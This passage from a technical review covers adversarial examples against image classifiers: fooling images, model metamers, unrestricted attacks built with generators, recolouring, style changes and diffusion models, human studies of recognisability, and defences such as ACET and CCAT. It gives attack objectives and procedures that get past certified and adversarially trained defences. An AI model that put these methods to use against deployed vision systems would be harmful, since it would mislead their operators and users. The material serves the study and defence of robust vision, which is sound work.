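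Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colours and simple shapes to rule out bad answers, and ran five experiments. In the first, people saw ten of the same images with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the researchers chose wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For a bright orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

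This is a hard test for people, because the researchers deliberately chose tempting alternatives. But the network chose "volcano" with over 99% confidence from 1,000 labels, including those three alternatives. People could use what they saw in the image to narrow down the options, but not to single one out.

Agreement also depended on which image represented the class. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several images per class, and a separate group of people picked the ones that looked most and least like the class. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar, although the network was equally confident in both sets.

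The two studies' results on static seem to conflict. Zhou and Firestone's participants matched evolved static to labels better than chance, and improved with practice. Dujmović and colleagues made new static by following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident, then showed people three such images and asked which contained the target object. People performed at chance overall, and did not do significantly better than chance on any single image. One likely reason for the conflict is that the two kinds of static differ. Zhou and Firestone noticed a small shape, often near the centre, in the evolved images, and static made with the gradient may have no such shape. The claim that people see nothing in static is therefore better supported for gradient-made images than for evolved ones.

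The last experiment bears most directly on transfer. From 10,000 evolved images, the researchers selected 20 that at least nine of ten ImageNet networks had labelled the same way, with a median confidence of 92.6%, excluding any that really showed the labelled object. People again did well at picking the networks' label when the other labels were random, but did worse than chance when the others fitted the image's visible features. Some distal images can therefore fool nearly every network in a varied group while people cannot identify the class. However, all ten networks were convolutional, and the experiment doesn't show how common such images are, because the researchers searched for them.

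This result weakens a conjecture by Zhou and Firestone. They expected an attack's images to tend to look like the target class to people if the attack makes visible changes, transfers well and fools a system that recognises objects about as well as people do. The 20 images met the first two conditions. They shared features with their target classes, which fits a weak version of the conjecture, but people found other labels at least as fitting.

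Zhou and Firestone showed that many fooling images contain visible clues to their labels, so calling them "totally unrecognisable" is too strong. Dujmović and colleagues found that these clues are usually too weak for people to identify the object, and that some images contain no clues people can use.

### Matching a photograph inside one model

Both studies started with images made to get a confident label. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead made images that a network processes almost exactly as it does a real photograph. They call these *model metamers*, after the colour-vision term for physically different lights that look the same to people.

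To make one, they choose a photograph $x_0$ and a stage $\ell$ of the network, start from white noise, and change the pixels to minimise

$$\frac{\|f_\ell(x)-f_\ell(x_0)\|_2}{\|f_\ell(x_0)\|_2},$$

where $f_\ell$ gives the network's activations at that stage. The Feature Distribution Attack uses the same fraction in the opposite way, to push an image's features away from where they started. Each stage of these networks computes its output from the stage before it, so once the activations match at one stage, they match at every later stage too. The network therefore gives the noise-start image the photograph's label with about the same confidence.

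The researchers showed people metamers from ten image classifiers and asked them to sort the images into 16 categories. People recognised metamers matched at an early stage, which looked much like the original photograph. Recognition fell as the matched stage moved deeper into the network, and it was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks that had learned without labels gave similar results, so training on labelled classes can't be the only cause.

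An unrecognisable late metamer is in effect a distal image, and it is particularly hard to detect. Its activations from the chosen stage onwards nearly match those of a real photograph, so a detector that uses only those activations can barely distinguish the two.

Feather and colleagues gave metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50 to 28 other networks, which also generally failed to give the photograph's label. Across 219 stages of many models, people recognised the same metamers that other networks recognised. The researchers conclude that each network ignores some differences between images that neither people nor other networks ignore.

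This fits the earlier finding that attacks on a network's last layers transfer badly. The correlation covers everything from near-copies of photographs to noise, so it leaves room for exceptions such as the 20 images that fooled nine of ten networks but not people. Dujmović and colleagues had been looking for such exceptions.

Adversarial training made late metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise, though people still recognised them less well than photographs. Training on random changes of the same size did not help in the same way. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with how well the metamers were recognised. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks about equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. That version blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents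 fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns.

Each person might have their own metamers, such as an image of noise that only their visual system would treat as a dog. Nobody can check, because making one requires access to the activations inside that person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that idiosyncratic metamers are unavoidable in a system that recognises objects, because changes to training and design greatly reduced them in networks.

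### When the noise becomes a picture

If the source model is robust enough, raising its confidence in a class can produce a picture of that class. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against changes of $L_2$ size 3. To generate an image of a class, they started from random noise with the average colours and layout of that class, then took 60 gradient steps to raise the classifier's confidence in it. They let the image move up to an $L_2$ distance of 40 from its starting point, which, spread evenly over the image, is about 26 steps on the 255-step brightness scale for each colour value.

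*MAGIC* (2022) credits Santurkar and colleagues with the first use of a robust classifier to generate images. Their randomly chosen samples look like their target classes. The starting noise helps the search somewhat because it already contains blurry traces of the class, but the same classifier could also turn rough hand-drawn sketches of animals into realistic-looking pictures, despite being only 45% accurate on ImageNet. *MAGIC* trains against smaller changes to keep more of the accuracy.

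The difference probably arises because adversarial training penalises a network for responding to small, scattered changes, which are enough to raise the score on an ordinary network. The search then has to make larger, coordinated changes, which are more likely to look like parts of the object.

Santurkar and colleagues used automatic scores instead of asking people to name the pictures. On the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate network labels the images confidently, their ImageNet pictures got 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. On a second measure, which compares generated images with real ones more directly, the pictures did much worse than BigGAN's. The researchers suggest that the Inception Score overrates their pictures because these are "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to transfer to other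 models. A high Inception Score can therefore come from realism, transfer or both.

### When is an image people can name still adversarial?

Whether an image is adversarial depends on what people see in it, not on how it was made. But people's answers depend on which alternatives they are offered. The same ten images got 50% agreement with one set of alternatives and 28% with another.

Asking people to choose from a list is too weak a test of recognition, because they must pick something even if they recognize nothing. None of the main experiments by Zhou and Firestone, Dujmović and colleagues or Feather and colleagues offered "none of these" as an answer. A stricter test would let people name the image freely or say that it shows nothing. If most people named the target class, the image would not count as distal.

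Many images will fall in between, and for those it makes more sense to compare the classifier's confidence with how strongly people agree. If 30% of people see a bagel and the rest see other things, 99% confidence in "bagel" is far too high. Zhou and Firestone object that classifiers can't distinguish looking *like* a bagel from looking to *be* one, since they must choose the best label available. This explains the choice of label but doesn't justify the confidence, because softmax can spread its probability over many classes. They also point out that applying softmax to people's votes could turn a modest lead into near-certainty. That would happen only if the votes were scaled up enough first, and such scaling would make any small preference look certain.

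An image can also be adversarial for one model but not for another. If an attacker uses a robust network to generate an image that the network classifies as a dog, and people also see a dog, then "dog" is the correct label. If a second network confidently classifies the same image as a cat, the image is an unrestricted adversarial example for the second network.

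## What if the norm bound is dropped but the image must stay recognisable?

An attacker who drops the norm bound but still needs a recognisable image must limit the change in some other way. The main methods rely on an image generator, on rules about which colours and textures may change, or on a model of what the subject looks like. The resulting images can fool classifiers that resist small pixel changes, including some with a mathematical guarantee of that resistance. Showing that people would still give these images their original labels is much harder. In tests with about 400 people, none of seven published attacks produced images that passed as unmodified.

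### Searching inside a generator

Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator turns a random code $z$ into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Their generator also takes a class as input. Given the class 3, it produces a handwritten 3, and changing the code changes the handwriting. The attacker searches for a code that produces a 3 that the victim model labels as something else.

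For a true class $s$ and a target class $t$, the attacker draws a random code $z^0$ of $m$ numbers, then uses gradients to find a code $z$ that minimises

$$-\log f(t \mid g(z,s)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\,0\} \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(s \mid g(z,s)).$$

Here $g$ is the generator, $f$ gives the victim's confidence in a class, and $c$ gives the confidence of an auxiliary classifier trained alongside the generator. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the three terms.

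- The first term raises the victim's confidence in the target class.
- The second costs nothing while every number in the code stays within $\varepsilon$ of its starting value, and grows after that. Its main purpose is variety, because without it the search might reach the same image from every starting code.
- The third keeps the auxiliary classifier confident in the true class.

So the attack limits distance in the generator's latent code instead of in the pixels. The third term is a weak guarantee, because the search also optimises the auxiliary classifier's output and could find an image that only that classifier classifies as a 3. People therefore have to check the results. This check is reliable, since the majority vote of the five workers matched the true label 99.6% of the time on ordinary MNIST digits.

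Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers that had *certified defences*, which come with a proof that no change within a norm bound can alter the classifier's label for certain images. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the proofs limit a bounded attack's success to 35.0% of the training images on one classifier and 5.8% on the other. The generator attack succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively.

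These figures measure different things. Every generated image in the test fooled the classifier, so the attack's success rate is the share that people labelled as the intended digit. That share was lowest for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%. The proofs remain valid because they only cover images close to a given digit.

Adversarial training did not stop the attack either. Targeted attacks without a norm bound succeeded 84% to 91% of the time on three adversarially trained classifiers, for handwritten digits, house numbers and faces. Bounded attacks on the same classifiers succeeded 10% to 60% of the time, even though they were untargeted, which is easier.

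A bounded attack can also beat a certified defence if the bound is large enough, but its images look worse. Song and colleagues raised the bound until an ordinary attack worked about as often as theirs, then showed people a real digit beside a synthetic one and asked which was synthetic. People spotted the bounded attack's images 92.9% of the time for one defence and 87.6% for the other, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for the generated ones. Guessing would give 50%, so people could still often tell the generated digits from real ones.

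### Changing colours and textures

Semantic attacks start from a photograph and change something that people don't need to recognise the subject. SemanticAdv, a simple one from 2018, shifts the hue and saturation of each pixel but leaves its brightness alone. Natural Color Fool, from 2022, divides the photograph into regions and recolours each with colours that are realistic for that kind of region. The colours can change a great deal, so the pixel distance can be large, but the shapes stay in place.

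Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, alter texture as well as colour. An encoder network turns the photograph $x$ into several channels of features, $\phi(x)$. The average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel capture much of the picture's style, while the pattern within the channel captures its content. The attack rescales only the style:

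$$\tilde\phi(x) = a_\sigma\,(\phi(x)-\mu) + a_\mu\,\mu, \qquad \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} \le a_\sigma, a_\mu \le \varepsilon.$$

A decoder then turns the altered features back into an image, and an extra term in the objective penalises images whose features differ from $\tilde\phi(x)$. The factors can differ between channels. With $\varepsilon = 3.5$, the maximum in the main experiments, a channel's average or spread can grow to 3.5 times its original value or shrink to less than a third of it.

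Many photographs need much less than the maximum. Liu and colleagues therefore try a fifth of it first, then two fifths, and so on, until a separate group of validation models is no longer confident in the true class. The validation models stand in for the unknown victim, so they should differ from the source models. If the two groups were the same, the search would stop too early, with changes that fool only the source models.

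### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Running this process backwards on a photograph gives noise from which the model can nearly reproduce the photograph. An attacker can alter this noise slightly and let the model generate a new version of the picture. But even a small alteration can change what the picture shows.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, deal with this in two stages:

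1. Train a small set of extra weights in Stable Diffusion on the one photograph, so that the model still produces something close to it when the starting noise changes.
2. Follow a source classifier's gradient to change the starting noise, staying within a fixed distance of its original value. During the last ten steps of generation, also nudge the unfinished image towards a wrong label. Average the gradient over several unfinished versions of the image, so that the result doesn't depend too closely on the source classifier.

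They separate the stages because similarity and attack success conflict. When they combined the two in a single objective, giving more weight to one made the other worse.

They tested the images against twelve defences, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a vision transformer as the source. The table shows the share of images that some of the defended models misclassified. ACA is an earlier diffusion attack:

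| Defence | Unaltered | Natural Color Fool | ACA | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6.2% | 26.8% | 59.7% | 72.4% |
| DiffPure (cleans the image with a diffusion model) | 15.4% | 39.6% | 63.7% | 71.2% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 6.8% | 27.4% | 59.8% | 72.5% |
| ResNet trained to rely on shape | 6.7% | 47.5% | 60.8% | 75.5% |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | 8.4% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 42.1% |
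| Average of all twelve | 6.9% | 31.6% | 57.5% | 70.2% |

The two-stage attack did best on eleven of the twelve tests, but the tests are not independent. Six of the defences are filters placed in front of the same Inception-v3 model that appears in the table. The attack succeeded 72.5% of the time without a filter and between 71.1% and 74.3% with one, so the filters made almost no difference. A filter that removes fine noise probably has little to remove, because the diffusion model has redrawn the whole picture. The attack did much worse on the adversarially trained vision transformer, even though the attack's source model was also a vision transformer.

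These success rates count every misclassified image, even if its subject is no longer recognisable. Jiang and colleagues support their claim of visual consistency with automatic similarity scores and example pictures. The 70.2% is therefore not directly comparable with Song and colleagues' rates, which include a human check of every label.

Limiting the change inside a generative model doesn't have to produce a large visible change. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, encode the photograph $x_0$ as a code $z_0$ and look for the smallest change to the code that alters the victim's label. They use only the victim's top label, without confidences or gradients. Instead of submitting the decoded picture, which would include the decoder's own errors, they add just the difference to the original:

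$$x' = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_0).$$

After 5,000 queries, the structural similarity between the two images was above 0.99, where 1 means identical. This attack limits distance in the code, but its images are about as close to the original as those of a tightly bounded attack.

### Keeping the subject but not the picture

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, don't try to stay close to any single photograph. They treat an attack as sampling from a product of two probability distributions:

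$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x).$$

The first, $p_{\text{vic}}$, is high for images the victim assigns to the target class. The second, $p_{\text{dis}}$, is high for images the attacker considers close enough to the original. If $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a bell curve around one photograph, its logarithm is a penalty on squared $L_2$ distance, so a soft norm constraint is a special case. Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a diffusion model trained on many pictures of one subject, such as a particular corgi. The attack can then change the dog's pose, the viewpoint and the background, as long as the image still shows the same dog.

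Their argument for why this helps starts with a distribution of the form $q(x) = e^{-\beta D(x,\mu)}/Z(\beta)$, where $D$ is the distance from a centre $\mu$ and a smaller $\beta$ means a wider spread. The mismatch between the victim's distribution $p$ and $q$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, changes with $\beta$ as follows:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_p[D] - \mathbb{E}_q[D].$$

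Images of the target class are usually further from the original than typical samples from $q$, so the right-hand side is positive, and widening $q$ reduces the mismatch. The two distributions then overlap more, and more images fool the victim while still showing the subject. The theorem only covers widening a distribution around a fixed centre, which simplifies the move from one photograph to a whole subject. But Zhang and colleagues also estimated a related mismatch for their trained models, and for every subject they tried, it was smaller with the full set of pictures.

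The experiment used 30 target classes and 26 subjects, each with five or six photographs plus 30 generated pictures for variety. For each of the 780 subject-target pairs, the attack drew ten samples and kept the best. With full access to a ResNet-50, it reached the target class 97.8% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the same method based on a single photograph.

The images transferred poorly. The best success rate on another network was 11.5%, even when success only required the target class to appear in the victim's top five predictions. That was better than the competing attacks and the 0.5% expected from random guessing, but a targeted attack that works so rarely would be unreliable against an unknown model.

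### Did the true label survive?

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* announced a bird-or-bicycle contest with rules designed around this problem. The two classes were chosen because people are unlikely to confuse them. Models must be accurate on ordinary pictures and can't avoid mistakes by abstaining on most of them. Attackers may submit any image, made in any way, and human labellers decide whether it clearly shows a bird or a bicycle. Ambiguous pictures and static don't count, so distal images are ineligible.

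It is unclear whether any defence ever got through the contest without a confident mistake. Fazlija and colleagues' 2025 literature review on unrestricted attacks cites the contest for its definition but reports no result from it.

In a 2021 competition, entrants altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs without access to the models they had to fool. An image scored points only if it fooled the model. Human referees also rated each image's quality from 1 to 5, or gave it zero if its meaning had changed. Liu and colleagues placed first out of 1,559 teams. They used a bounded pixel attack instead of their style attack, and chose the bound separately for each photograph. Fazlija and colleagues point out that this is technically a restricted attack. Its win isn't surprising, since referees who mark down visible changes are also imposing a limit.

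Fazlija and colleagues wanted a statistically sound test of whether edited images look untouched. The tolerance in their definition is 0.2 points between the average ratings of altered and real images, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The test works as follows:

1. Recruit people online and screen them for colour blindness, since many attacks change colours.
2. Show them six pairs of images and ask which one someone has modified. Anyone who gets more than one pair wrong can't continue.
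3. Have each person rate 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images, chosen at random, plus six images that check whether they are paying attention.
4. Test whether the two average ratings are equivalent.

The last step is an equivalence test, which treats the difference as larger than 0.2 unless the data show otherwise. The usual significance test checks for a difference, and a study may fail to find one because it had too few participants. With an equivalence test, an attack can't pass just because the study was small.

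The victim was a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255, and each attack tried to alter 2,966 photographs that the model classified correctly. The first six attacks had full access to the victim, while the last, Liu and colleagues' style attack, relied on transfer:

| Attack | What it changes | Fooled the victim | Rating, altered | Rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
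| cAdv | Colours, through a colourisation model | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours, region by region | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | A diffusion model's code | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | A diffusion model's samples | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | A diffusion model's code | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| Style attack | Colour and texture | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 |

All seven attacks failed. The style attack came closest, but its images were still rated about 1.0 points below real photographs, five times the tolerance. The two attacks with the most convincing images also fooled the victim model least often. SemanticAdv, the simplest attack, had a higher average rating than four of the other six.

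The participants knew they were looking for modifications, so someone scrolling past the same images might notice much less. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that attacking a robust model may also have required larger changes than in the attacks' original papers.

A more basic limitation is that participants rated whether an image looked modified, not what it showed. A lizard with bright red patches looks edited but is still a lizard. The test therefore can't show whether an image has kept its label, and attacks that fail it might still succeed under the bird-or-bicycle rules. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. Some of these may no longer show the original class, and finding out how many would require a labelling test like Song and colleagues'.

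Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human ratings. A ranking that combined eight of them put Natural Color Fool first, although people rated its images lowest. GPT-4o, using the same scale as the human raters, flagged 95% of that attack's images as modified but only 29% of AdvPP's. Checking an attack with GPT-4o would cost about $5 instead of $293, so it may be useful for catching obvious failures, but it can't show that an attack is hard to notice.

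### Do they transfer better than bounded attacks?

It depends on how the victim was trained. Liu and colleagues made bounded and style-based images on the same source models, with a maximum pixel change of 20 out of 255 for the bounded ones. On an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2, their best bounded attack succeeded 82.5% of the time and the style attack 58.3%. They then tried the same images on other victims. The table gives the victims' accuracy, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack:

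| Victim | Unaltered | Bounded | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L transformer | 99.1% | 58.7% | 61.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 99.5% | 78.6% | 86.0% |
| ResNet trained on heavily distorted images | 96.1% | 41.4% | 63.2% |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 80.3% | 78.1% | 47.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained ("Free") | 77.3% | 73.0% | 35.1% |

The bounded attack was stronger on the first three models but barely affected the adversarially trained ones, whose accuracy fell by more than 30 points under the style attack. Adversarial training evidently made these models robust to small pixel changes but not to changes in style. The pixel and style limits have no common scale, however, so the comparison is better evidence of which defences fail against which attack than of which attack is stronger overall.

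The style attack's success here seems to conflict with its 3.6% success rate in the test by Fazlija and colleagues, whose victim model was also adversarially trained. One likely reason is that they used only the photographs that their victim model classified correctly with the highest confidence, which are harder to push across a decision boundary.

A second comparison uses LiDAR (laser scanning). In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that label every pixel of a scan as road, car, building and so on. Their diffusion model generates a scan from a map of the intended labels, and the attack nudges the scan towards labelling errors during the second half of generation. The researchers measured how much the networks' labelling score fell relative to unattacked generated scans.

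At a medium setting, the diffusion attack lowered a second network's score by 40.1%, compared with 21.7% for a bounded attack with the smallest budget. An automatic measure rated the two sets of scans about equally realistic, and Bouras and colleagues conclude that their attack can transfer better at comparable realism. But in their results, a bounded attack with four times that budget did better than the diffusion attack on both transfer and realism, lowering the score by 60.0% and producing scans that the measure rated slightly more realistic.

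The automatic measure may miss some of the noise that makes bounded attacks visible, and Bouras and colleagues' example scans do show more of this noise at high budgets. The labels are also uncertain. The researchers treat the label map that guided the generator as the truth, but the two networks scored only 9% and 19% on the unattacked scans. Either the networks perform poorly on generated scans or the scans don't match their label maps well.

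Making one attack stronger usually improves transfer at the cost of a more visible change:

- Bouras and colleagues increased the strength of their nudges in three steps. The second network's score fell by 18.7%, then 40.1%, then 58.4%, while the scans became less realistic.
- Jiang and colleagues' main attack, with a ResNet-50 as the source, fooled the other models 88.0% of the time, with a structural similarity to the originals of 0.69. A variant that changes the text prompt's representation instead of the starting noise had a similarity of 0.82 and succeeded 62.1% of the time.
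- Zhang and colleagues had two ways to choose among samples that ranked the target class equally high. Taking the one with the highest confidence in that class gave a top-five transfer rate of 11.5% on DenseNet-161 and a similarity score of 0.88 in a user study. Taking the one with the lowest confidence gave 3.9% and 0.97.

A larger change helps an adversarial image transfer because two models' decision boundaries don't coincide, so an image that barely crosses the first may not cross the second. Song and colleagues' digits are consistent with this. After they removed images with the wrong human label, the remaining digits fooled other MNIST classifiers only 5% to 23% of the time. Adding noise of up to 0.3 per pixel raised the range to 15% to 37%, though much of that gain may come from what is effectively an attack with a large norm bound.

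The trade-off does not extend to individual images from the same attack. Images that people found convincing were about as likely to transfer as ones that looked obviously edited. Fazlija and colleagues compared each image's human rating with how many of four other models it fooled, and the correlations were all between −0.16 and 0.08.

### Why distal images are the opposite failure

A classifier that mislabels a recognisable image misses or overrides evidence that people can see. This differs from confidently labelling a distal image, in which the classifier detects evidence for a class but people see none.

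Fixing one failure therefore needn't fix the other. A classifier could learn to reject static and still confidently call a recoloured bird a bicycle. It could also learn to recognise birds well in any colour or style and still have to assign static to one of its classes. Abstaining on both images would avoid a confident mistake, but it is ideal only for the static, because the recoloured bird should be classified as a bird.

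Attackers nevertheless make the two kinds of image in similar ways. In Song and colleagues' attack, the generator and the auxiliary classifier keep the digit readable. If the attacker searches over pixels instead of codes and drops the last two terms of the loss, the attack only raises the victim's confidence in the target class, which is how attackers make distal images.

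## Can a classifier learn to reject distal images?

A classifier can learn to reject the kinds of distal image it was trained on, and some methods also reject kinds that weren't in the training data. But most tests gave the attacker much less freedom than an attacker would have in a real distal attack. The same methods help much less against images that look normal.

### Adding a class for fooling images

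One possible remedy is to give the network an extra class for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against one network and added them to the training set under a new label. They then trained a second network on the expanded set and attacked it in the same way.

The MNIST experiment continued through a series of 15 networks. Fooling images made up about a quarter of the last network's training set, but new ones still reached a median confidence of 99.15% on that network. The median had fallen to 73% and 76% on two earlier networks, but it recovered in the next round both times.

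On ImageNet, one round of retraining with fooling images as an extra class cut the classifier's median confidence on new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. According to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, error on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining helped only when the fooling class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary class.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images in the fooling class, although people had bred those images to look like something. The network had evidently learned to detect CPPN images rather than images without a recognisable object.

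Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 10,000 fooling images in the extra class. They seem to have retrained a separate copy of each network for each attack. The table shows the attacks' median confidence before and after retraining:

| Network | CPPN | Direct encoding | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
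| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Retraining clearly worked in only one of the nine cases, ResNet-50 against direct encoding, and even there the attack succeeded on 35% of the classes. SPOOF, which changes one random pixel value at a time, reached a median of 99.72% on a retrained ResNet-50. Retraining may have slowed SPOOF down, since it had 150,000 queries per class instead of 50,000.

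These results probably understate what retraining can do, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only each network's final layer. The earlier layers computed the same features as before, and a new final layer can't separate a fooling image from a photograph if their features are nearly the same. Nguyen and colleagues had retrained all of AlexNet, which took about ten days. This difference may explain why the CPPN attack lost 76 percentage points in Nguyen's experiment and only 7 in Gupta's.

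### Teaching the network to be unsure

Another option is to keep the original classes and train the network to spread its confidence evenly over them when an image shows nothing recognizable. Hein and colleagues tried this with noise images, half made of random values and half made by shuffling the pixels of training photographs. They blurred all the images to give them some larger structure.

Training on the noise alone leaves gaps, because an attacker can start from a noise image and search nearby for one that the network is confident about. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) runs that search during training. It minimises

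$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i)}_{\text{ordinary images}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\|u'-u\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\max_k\, \log p_k(u')\Big]}_{\text{worst case near noise}}.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $u$ is a noise image and $u'$ is the nearby image with the highest confidence in any class. This second term is lowest when all the classes get equal confidence. Each pixel value in $u'$ could differ from its value in $u$ by up to 0.3, and half of every training batch was noise.

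In the test, Hein and colleagues gave the attacker the same limit of 0.3 but 200 steps instead of the 40 used in training. The first three columns of results show the network's average confidence in its top class on the optimised noise:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | ACET | Test error, ordinary | Test error, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 10.2% | 16.2% | 0.51% | 0.66% |
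| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 94.6% | 10.1% | 3.53% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 98.5% | 1.3% | 31.97% | 32.24% |

ACET brought the confidence close to an even split across classes (10% for the first three datasets and 1% for CIFAR-100) with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on noise without the search did about as well on MNIST but failed on the other three datasets.

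The benefit didn't extend to unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training data. A CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was 76.4% with or without ACET.

ACET also didn't cover every kind of noise. When Hein and colleagues ran the scaled-noise test described earlier, ACET cut the share of clipped images classified with over 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN the share was still 50.2%. The typical scaling factor on SVHN was about 50, which turns about 98% of the pixel values fully white, so the images were quite unlike the blurred noise in the training set. Without clipping, the ReLU theorem still applies, and scaling the noise far enough always restored the high confidence.

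### Confidence that falls as the image changes

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, start from real images instead of noise. Ordinary adversarial training tells the network to stay confident in the correct class throughout a small region around each image. It gives no instruction about what to do outside that region, and the network often stays confident there too. Their method, CCAT, teaches the network to become less confident as the image moves away from the original:

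1. Take an image $x$ with label $y$ and find the change $\delta$, with no pixel value moving by more than $\varepsilon$, that most raises the confidence in some wrong class.
2. Train the network on the altered image with the target

$$\tilde y = \lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1-\min\big(1, \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}.$$

3. Train on unaltered images with their normal labels in the other half of each batch.
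4. When the network is in use, reject any image whose highest confidence is below a threshold.

Here $\mathrm{onehot}(y)$ puts all the probability on the correct class, and $1/K$ spreads it evenly over the $K$ classes. With $\rho = 10$, the target quickly approaches an even split as the perturbation grows. For ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 100% on the original image, 41% when the largest pixel change is a tenth of the maximum $\varepsilon$, and 10.1% when it is half. Training includes no perturbations larger than $\varepsilon$, but the hope is that the network can easily extend the even split to them.

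Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the ordinary images it classifies correctly. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. LID and MAHA are two earlier detectors that examine a network's internal features, and they used a larger network than the other methods:

| Method | Error on ordinary images | Same, after rejection | Error on perturbed photographs | Distal images accepted |
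|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Adversarial training | 16.6% | 15.5% | 62.7% | 75.0% |
| CCAT | 10.1% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| LID | 6.4% | 4.9% | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| MAHA | 6.4% | 4.9% | 94.1% | 2.4% |

CCAT also accepted none of the distal images on MNIST or SVHN, while an ordinary network accepted 100% and 87.1%.

However, the attack in this test was weak. It started from random static and could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (about 8 steps out of 255), or by 0.3 on MNIST. The distal attacks described earlier have no such limit. LID and MAHA failed on nearly all the perturbed photographs but did almost as well as CCAT on the distal images, which also suggests that the test was easy to pass.

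Another test let the attacker change pixels by any amount, but only in a three-pixel border around a photograph. CCAT's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 66.1%. These images aren't distal, because they still contain most of a real photograph, but the result is a reason not to assume that CCAT would withstand an unbounded search from noise.

The error rate measured for this kind of defence depends heavily on the strength of the attack. On SVHN, CCAT had an error rate of 23.6% against the best single attack on perturbed images. The rate rose to 39.1% when Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the worst result for each image.

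### Checking whether a class could have produced the image

Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that generative models might be harder to fool. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a generative model learns how likely the image itself is, so it could discount its label when the image is very improbable. They couldn't test this on ImageNet because the generative models of the time didn't scale to such large images.

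Schott and colleagues built a classifier of this kind for MNIST, which they call *analysis by synthesis*. It has a separate decoder $G_k$ for each digit, trained only on examples of that digit, that turns a short code $z$ into an image. To classify an image $x$, the model looks for the code that best reproduces it with each decoder. It tries 8,000 random codes per digit and then improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Up to a constant, the score for digit $k$ is

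$$\ell_k(x) = -\min_z\left[\frac{\|G_k(z)-x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\|z\|_2^2}{2}\right].$$

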